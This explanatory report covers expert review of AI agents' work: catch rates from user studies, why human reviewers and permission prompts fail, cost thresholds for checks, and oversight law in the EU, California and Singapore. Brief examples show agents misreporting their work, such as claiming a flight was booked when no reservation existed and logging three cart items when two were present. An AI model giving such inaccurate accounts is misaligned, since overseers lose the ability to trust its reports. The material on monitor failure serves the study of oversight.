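# Expert review of AI agents' work: when it can be reduced, and how evals are kept current

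## What does it mean for an expert to review an agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps with little direction, using tools such as a web browser, a company database or a program that runs code. There is no single agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework lists agents' common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal.

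Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, so many organisations ask a subject-matter expert to check the agents' work. A subject-matter expert is someone qualified to do the task, and so to judge whether the agent did it well. A reviewer without that qualification may miss problems. For example, IMDA warns that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the engineering expertise to tell whether the code is robust.

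At a hypothetical company, an agent drafts 1,000 contract summaries a week. For each summary, it opens the contract and its amendments, finds the clauses on price, liability and termination, and writes a page that the sales and finance staff act on. Two per cent of the summaries, or 20 a week, contain a serious error, such as a notice period of 30 days where the contract says 90. A lawyer's check takes 15 minutes and costs $50. Checking every summary takes 250 hours a week, the full-time work of more than six lawyers, and costs $50,000. That is $2,500 per serious error if the lawyers catch all 20. Real reviewers miss some, so the cost per error caught would be higher.

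### What the reviewer looks at

The lawyer's simplest option is to read the agent's final output alongside the contract. The trajectory is the full record of the steps, tool calls and intermediate results that led to that output. The output and the trajectory can disagree with the facts in different ways. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say that the flight is booked even if the database contains no reservation, so a reviewer who reads only the message hasn't verified the booking.

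Reviewing only the finished document can miss errors even when the task is a summary, where the document is the whole product. If an agent summarizes a superseded draft of a contract and a lawyer checks the summary against that same draft, everything matches but the summary is wrong. The mistake is visible only at the step where the agent picked the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that output review alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise during execution. The paper also concedes that this is difficult, because agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

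A reviewer can also step in earlier, by approving the agent's plan before it starts or by confirming a single action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a low-level step, while an operator who watches every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, a lawyer would approve the plan "open the signed contract, extract the clauses, write the summary", but the agent could still open the wrong file when carrying it out.

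Reviewers who see more of an agent's trajectory do not necessarily check more of its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies, of twelve people each, to test how well reading the whole trajectory works. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets its user edit the plan, approve irreversible actions, read the record of steps and check a closing summary. One participant, whose task was to order a pizza, believed a log that listed three items added to the cart when the cart held two. People found the full record verbose and repetitive, but a summary of the process could hide errors in how the agent had carried it out. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

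### Stopping errors and measuring them

Review has two purposes, which organisations tend to confuse. Gate review is a check that an output must pass before it takes effect, and it protects the people who would rely on that output. For example, the finance staff receive the summary only after the lawyer signs it off. Audit review measures quality by checking a sample of outputs, which need not be held back, and the results inform a decision about the agent.

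An audit catches too few errors to work well as a gate. If the lawyers read a random 50 of the 1,000 summaries, the other 950 go out unread, and those contain 19 of the week's 20 errors on average. Each of these is an escaped error, a wrong output that takes effect because nobody reviewed it or the reviewer missed the error.

A full gate, however, is also a very good audit. The company gets 1,000 expert verdicts a week on every kind of contract, including kinds that nobody would have thought to sample. If the error rate doubled, the lawyers would reject about 40 summaries a week instead of 20, and somebody would notice within days. If the company drops the gate and keeps only the random sample of 50, the lawyers should expect to find one error a week on average. In about 36% of weeks they will find none, even if they catch every error in the sample. If the error rate then doubles to 4%, they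 will still find none in 13% of weeks.

So a company that cuts gate review loses most of its measurements just as it starts to depend on them. It can replace some of them with 50 checks a week, which cost $2,500, but it has to budget for these separately. The sample also has to be random, because if the lawyers keep reading only the largest contracts, the company learns nothing about the rest.

Even when an expert must approve every output, the override rate is hard to interpret. This is how often reviewers reject or modify what the agent did, and IMDA recommends that organisations track it because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But a low rate may equally be a sign of a good agent. Telling the two apart requires an audit, in which a second expert rechecks some of the outputs that the first one approved.

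### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

Much of the literature classifies oversight by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system produces something and acts on it, but definitions of these positions vary. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, each output passes through an in-the-loop reviewer, while an on-the-loop supervisor monitors aggregate behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a causal test from Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process cannot generate an output without them, and on the loop if they are outside the default chain of events but can prevent, modify or override its output.

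The causal version is easier to apply because it depends on what happens when the lawyer does nothing. The lawyer is in the loop if the summary then waits in a queue, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless the lawyer objects. In review after the fact, the lawyer periodically reads logs or a sample, by which time staff may already be using the summaries. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, this is still on-the-loop oversight, but the lawyer can make corrections only later. Gate review as defined above puts the expert in the loop, and most audit review happens after the fact.

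Sources disagree less about the drawbacks of each arrangement than about what to call it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and says reviewers are liable to start rubber-stamping when volume rises. On-the-loop monitoring is faster but depends on human vigilance, which fades. It also describes a position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance. This scales well, but people notice harm to any one individual late. For an agent with a long task, it regards approving every action as inherently impossible.

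Most deployments fall between the extremes. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

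An expert has to check an agent's work before it leads to something the company can't undo. If an agent takes an irreversible action before it asks for approval, Zhu and Cai write, the exchange is "notification rather than control". The company can withdraw a bad summary the next morning, but it can't take back a termination notice that a manager has already sent because of that summary.

### What an eval is

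The two sources of evidence about an agent are experts' verdicts on its live work and evals. An eval is a repeatable test of an AI system, made of tasks, a way to run them and a way to grade the results. In the contract company, a task would be one contract and the criteria for a good summary of it. A run is one attempt by the agent at that task (Anthropic calls it a trial). A grader is whatever assesses some aspect of the attempt, and the score combines the grades, for instance as the share of tasks where every grader passed the attempt.

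One run per task is rarely enough, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same contract. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. The number to report depends on how the agent is used. The contract company gets one attempt at each summary, and its staff need that attempt to be right.

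There are three kinds of grader. The first is ordinary code, which could check that every date and sum in the summary also appears in the contract. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same answer each time, but it is brittle. For example, a check for "90 days" will fail a correct summary that has "ninety days". The second is an AI judge, a language model that grades output against written criteria, such as "the summary lists every ground on which the customer may terminate". An AI judge can handle free text, but it can be wrong and its verdicts may vary between runs, so Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. The third is a person, ideally a subject-matter expert, whose judgement Anthropic considers the gold standard, though slow and expensive.

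Unlike an audit, an eval lets the company test a new model or a new set of instructions before any customer's contract is involved, and compare the result with last month's on identical tasks. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and looking for those failures in bug trackers and support queues. The contract company learns of most real failures because a lawyer catches them at the gate. If lawyers review less there, the company also collects fewer failures to turn into tests.

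### Why organisations want to check less

Cost is the most obvious reason. In *Where AI agents pay off*, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of an agent performing a customer-service task in banking. This is the source of the broader claim that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an agent's running costs. Variable costs grow with each task and exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Payments for the model's processing of text account for another 20 to 25% of variable costs, and McKinsey notes that the model's share can be significant for code generation. McKinsey gives no method or sample for the oversight figure, so it is best treated as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work.

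The estimate is easy to believe, at least for work like the contract summaries. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. McKinsey quotes a price of about $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in early July 2026, so reading a contract of 20,000 tokens and writing a summary of 1,000 costs 13 cents. Even if the agent reread the contract ten times, the tokens would cost about a dollar, compared with $50 for the lawyer, so anyone told to cut the cost of this workflow will look first at the lawyer's review.

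Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop oversight. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" once confidence had built up. IMDA, a public body that doesn't sell agents, also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

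There is much better evidence on the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. Colleagues usually review it before merging it into the product, so this is gate review by experts. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

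To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which accounts for developers adopting the tools at different dates. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Under the strictest controls for company-wide trends, they attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

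Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People at the company were reviewing more changes than ever, but the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled. That is roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes, if the percentages and the volume start from the same months. About half of all pull requests were still approved without any comment, and the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Late in the period, the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The difference-in-differences design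 supports the claim about output, but the review figures only describe what happened at one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet.

The quality indicators barely moved, but He et al. do not take this as proof that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed nearly flat, but a merge means that a change passed review, and once review becomes lenient or automatic, "the gate itself has changed". They give more weight to what happened after merging. Reverts of earlier changes fell slightly as a share of the total, and in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not cover defects that nobody had found yet, and fewer people were looking for them.

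## How many of an agent's errors do expert reviewers catch?

Four quantities determine how many errors get past review. N is the number of outputs and p is the share of them that are wrong, so the agent makes N × p errors. A share r of those errors reaches a reviewer. The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong on seeing them. Review therefore removes a share r × s of the errors, and the rest escape:

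escaped errors = N × p × (1 − r × s)

At the contract company, N is 1,000 and p is 2%, so the agent makes 20 serious errors a week. If the lawyers check every summary, r is 1. With a catch rate of 0.6, they stop 12 errors and miss the other 8. The cost per error caught rises from $2,500 to about $4,170.

In the formula, r is the share of all errors that are in the summaries the lawyers read, which can differ from the share of summaries they read. If they read a random 30% of summaries, r is 0.3 and about 16 errors escape. If the company can pick a 30% that contains 15 of the 20 errors, r is 0.75 and 11 escape. But a low catch rate limits how much reading more summaries can help. At s = 0.3, 14 errors escape even if the lawyers read every summary.

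The formula also makes three unsafe assumptions. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they recognise, that they never spoil a good output, and that s stays the same however many outputs arrive and however few of them are wrong.

### Catch rates in experiments

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Claude Code is a programming agent that, in manual mode, asks the user's permission before running a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier that automatically blocks risky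 actions stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point to the share stopped.

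Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file wouldn't have harmed them, and a developer with a live database might read prompts more carefully. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A tester interrupted by a prompt during other work is also in a different position from a lawyer who sits down to check a document. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence about permission prompts but much weaker evidence about expert review of finished work.

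A simulation with doctors comes closer to the lawyer's situation. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Qualified people doing a familiar task therefore caught 25% to 35% of the errors, although the sample was small and the replies did not go to real patients.

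Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared visible and silent errors in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment describing the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement. For example, one program failed to subtract refunds when totalling members' charges. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

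The participants readily spotted the visible defects, which is unsurprising because the screen showed a failed check and they could not move on until it passed. They found and fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. It was 75% for the ignored refunds but 8% for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. It also rose with skill, from 17% among self-described beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, of whom there were only seven. How often a participant used AI agents made no detectable difference.

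The participants' confidence was almost useless for spotting missed errors. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find most of the errors its reviewers miss by asking them which approvals they feel unsure about.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested reviewers under favourable conditions. Twelve employees of a technology company judged completed answers to research questions from the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. They knew that their only job was to decide whether each answer was correct, could use the web freely, and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants' overall accuracy was 73% with the standard interface and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that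 they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of items with an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | a coding agent's commands | one planted per session | 13.6% |
| 20 primary care doctors | AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 in 18 | 25–35% |
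| 36 people with basic Python or better | a coding agent's programs | 2 in 6 silent, 2 in 6 visible | 39% of the silent ones |
| 12 technology employees | a browsing agent's answers | half | 54% |

The catch rate of 0.6 assumed for the lawyers is higher than all of these. Lawyers who spend 15 minutes on a document in their own field may well do better than the people in these experiments, but a company that hasn't measured its catch rate has no good reason to assume that they do.

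### Why reviewers miss errors

In the table, the catch rate rises with the share of items that contain an error. The four experiments differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence, but it matches what psychologists call the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred items has little reason to look long at the next one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using laboratory tasks meant to resemble luggage screening or mammogram reading.

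The effect is a problem for anyone who relies on review, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. A full-time lawyer at the contract company checks about 160 summaries a week and should come across about three serious errors. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the same lawyer would come across one every three weeks. If the error rate only halved, from 2% to 1%, the agent would make 10 errors a week. Of these, 4 would escape at the old catch rate of 0.6, 6 at a rate of 0.4, and 8 at a rate of 0.2, which is as many as before the improvement. It's unclear how far the catch rate would fall for lawyers, since searching an image is much quicker than reading a contract.

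Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar over a much shorter period. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single good result was enough for people to relax again, but only six participants saw the second sequence, and the researchers treat the finding as suggestive. Across all orderings, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

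Another cause is automation bias, which means accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A lawyer who first reads "notice period: 30 days" in the summary then looks for confirmation in the contract, and may find a 30-day period that applies to something else.

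Reviewers miss many errors despite checking the work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 silent-defect cases and found that in 65 they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something relevant to the requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. In five of these 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't understand what it meant. In another four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so the formula's s should be the share of errors that reviewers both recognise and correct. Telling reviewers to be more careful would help little in the 23 cases with only generic checks, because those participants needed to know what could go wrong.

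Having more work to review makes all of this worse, because careful checking takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 on those they didn't, although some of the difference is time spent fixing the defect after finding it. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the review load per person roughly doubled. If the contract company doubled its volume without hiring, reviewers would have seven or eight minutes for each summary.

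People can also respond to a high volume of checks by turning them off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a developer can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. About 62% of users have at some point either turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In the formula, those users have lowered r as well as s. Together with the experiment, the 97% approval rate looks a lot like habit, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

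### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who no longer does the task may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

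*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The researchers compared two periods without randomising, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could also explain the drop.

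A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting rate after adjustment for the patients and other factors, so they had neither lost any detectable skill nor learned much from the AI.

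The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish figure. Both studies also covered short periods of use by doctors who still performed the whole procedure themselves. A lawyer who only checks summaries may go years without writing one. Nobody has measured how that affects the lawyer's judgement, so skill loss is a plausible risk, with one study for it and one against.

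### Can a reviewer make the result worse?

The escaped-error formula accounts only for errors that reviewers remove, but reviewers can also add errors by "correcting" something that was right. The company's agent produces 980 good summaries a week. If the lawyers introduced a serious error into 1.2% of them, they would create about 12 new errors, as many as they catch at s = 0.6.

The best evidence that this matters in general is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

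On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, an AI working alone was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 81% of the time on the birds, and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

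The lawyers' own error rate therefore matters to the contract company. If lawyers working alone made serious errors in 5% of summaries and the agent did so in 2%, the agent would already be the better summariser, and the company should want evidence that the lawyers' changes improve the agent's work. Few organisations know their experts' error rate, because most never measured it before introducing an agent.

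This result may not apply to all expert review of agents' work. The experiments varied widely, and about 85% of the measurements came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as real or fake. In the roughly 10% where people created something open-ended, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), though this could be chance. The experiments also predate today's agents and mostly measured average performance, whereas a company might accept a few more small mistakes in return for catching the one that would lose it a lawsuit. A lawyer comparing a summary with the contract also has a source to check against, unlike someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake.

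### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these effects into one argument, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is currently doing, and skill in the task itself, all of which fade without use. A capable agent leaves the person little to do except approve its work, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

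The paper also describes a possible feedback loop specific to AI, though it remains a conjecture. Developers train models partly on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour outputs that are easy to approve over outputs that are right, which would make the next reviewers' job even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts across many steps and the user has to authorise its actions as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but argue that an explanation can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgement, and doesn't help someone who has been approving actions all afternoon.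 The meta-analysis offers some support for this, since neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Reviewers' attention does seem to decline, judging by the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, but the evidence that they lose skill is mixed. There is also some evidence that reviewers can improve. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so part of the gain may be due to practice. Still, in ordinary work a lawyer who misses an error usually never hears about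 it, and that lack of feedback may do as much damage as the reviewing itself.

### What raises the catch rate?

People object more often when they review plans than when they review single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan comes up once per task and gives users something to disagree with. But the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans users approved. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, or because plans are wrong more often than commands are.

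Changing what the reviewer sees has had disappointing results. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three summaries of the agent's work. Participants judged wrong answers correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, although each design came with different tasks. When the researchers built the list into a full interface and tested it properly, the catch rate didn't change. People found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks may have contributed, since the interface showed a tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met.

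Reviewers can counter anchoring directly by making their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. The lawyer would open the contract and write down the price, the liability cap and the notice period before looking at the summary, which would make any mismatch obvious. Mitchell and colleagues recommend steps like this based on research into AI-assisted decisions, but warn that users may dislike systems that make them work this way. How much it would help someone checking an agent's document is unknown. Because the lawyer has to redo part of the agent's work, it probably makes sense only for the few clauses where an error would be expensive.

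Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Breaks and rotation address fatigue. For permission prompts, Anthropic's figures suggest that a break that restored the testers completely would raise the share of dangerous commands they block from 5% to about 17%, so they would still approve about 83%. Whether or not practice without AI prevents deskilling, it could also help the company compare its experts with its agent. If the lawyers summarised 20 contracts a month unaided and a colleague checked the results, the company would start to learn how the two compare.

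A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two lawyers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84% and miss about 3 of the 20 errors, while one lawyer alone would miss 8. But some errors are hard for everybody, as the range from 8% to 75% in *Looks Fine to Me* shows. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 30%. Each lawyer still catches 60% on average, but together they catch only 75% and miss 5 errors. The company would pay another $50,000 a week to catch three more errors.

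Planting errors is the most useful remedy, mainly because it shows how many errors reviewers miss. The company puts known mistakes into some summaries, records whether the lawyers find them, and removes them before anybody relies on the summaries. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planting also makes errors less rare, which should counteract the prevalence effect, and it lets the company give reviewers feedback that they don't get from ordinary work. No trial has yet measured how much planting raises the catch rate for agents' work.

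At the contract company, planting 20 errors a week would cost $1,000 in lawyers' time and roughly double the number of errors the lawyers come across. After five weeks, the company would have 100 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, so if every planted error were a wrong notice period, the company would learn only how well its lawyers check notice periods.

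## Which outputs need an expert's check, and which can go without?

### Where the law decides

For some decisions, the law settles whether a person must check an AI system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They don't have to look at each output before it takes effect, and the oversight measures need only be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to intervene, which a person on the loop can do.

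The EU AI Act requires a check of every case only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 would probably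 cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that summarises a company's commercial contracts.

California has a much stricter rule for health insurers. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars them from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. An expert must therefore decide every denial, not merely approve it. The ban on software doesn't mention approvals, which seems to leave insurers more room to automate them, although the requirement that a licensed professional determine medical necessity is worded more broadly. In the escaped-error formula, the statute sets r to 1 for denials but can't set s, so a tired doctor may still miss a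 wrongful denial.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published guidelines on 7 October 2026 setting out how it expects banks, insurers and other financial institutions to manage AI risk. Institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading e-mails or summarising internal meeting notes, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).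 The reported expectations and examples do not include a check of every case.

A bank that ran the contract-summary agent would have to judge for itself how much harm a bad summary could do. The draft guidelines named contract review tools among the uses in scope. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of banks, asset managers and law firms, asked MAS to treat these tools as lower-risk, with minimal obligations, because they affect clients only indirectly. That reasonably describes most summaries, but not one that leads a manager to terminate the wrong contract.

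MAS has also published a framework for agents that act on their own, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when it sends them for human review, and what it records before an action goes ahead. Fintech News Singapore gives payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples. SAFR is a proposal, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what more to say about agents.

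### When a check is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company can compare what a check costs with what it is likely to save. Let p now be the probability that a particular output is wrong, L the loss if the error takes effect, and c the cost of a check. With a catch rate of s, a check saves p × s × L on average, and is worth making when

p × s × L > c

Dividing both sides by s × L shows that a check pays for itself when the error probability is above c / (s × L). If a serious error costs the contract company $5,000, the catch rate is 0.6 and a check costs $50, this threshold is 50 / 3,000, or about 1.7%.

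The average summary has a 2% chance of a serious error, so checking every summary only just pays. The lawyers catch 12 serious errors a week, which saves $60,000, and their time costs $50,000. But the risk varies widely between summaries. A two-page renewal may have a 0.2% chance of an error and a lease with nine amendments a 10% chance. In that case, the company loses $50 by checking the renewal and gains $300 by checking the lease.

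The loss also differs between cases, so the company should rank summaries by p × L, not just p. A contract with a 0.5% chance of a $50,000 error is worth checking, because the check saves $150 on average. A contract with a 4% chance of a $1,000 error isn't, because the check saves $24 on average, which is less than the check costs.

L is lower when errors can be reversed. If staff notice half of the errors before acting on them, and correcting each of those costs $200, the average loss falls to $2,600 and the threshold rises to 3.2%. If the agent itself sent termination notices, and a wrong one lost the company a customer worth $200,000, the threshold would be about 0.04%, or one error in 2,400. No company could show that its agent was that reliable on a particular notice, so it would check them all.

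Making the output easier to verify lowers c. If the agent gave the page and clause for each figure, the lawyer might need only five minutes, and the threshold would drop to about 0.6%. This assumes the catch rate stays at 0.6. But a lawyer who reads only the cited clauses will miss an amendment the agent overlooked, and if that reduced the catch rate to 0.3, the threshold would be twice as high.

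Delay adds to c. If a sales team loses $30 for every summary that waits a day in the lawyers' queue, a check costs $80 in total and the threshold is 2.7%. Delay can also make review useless, for example when an agent has to block a fraudulent payment within seconds.

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, proposes a similar list of factors for banks: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. The first three describe L and the last describes p. His list leaves out the catch rate, but he wants banks to collect evidence on where intervention finds material problems and where it only adds delay. He also notes that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

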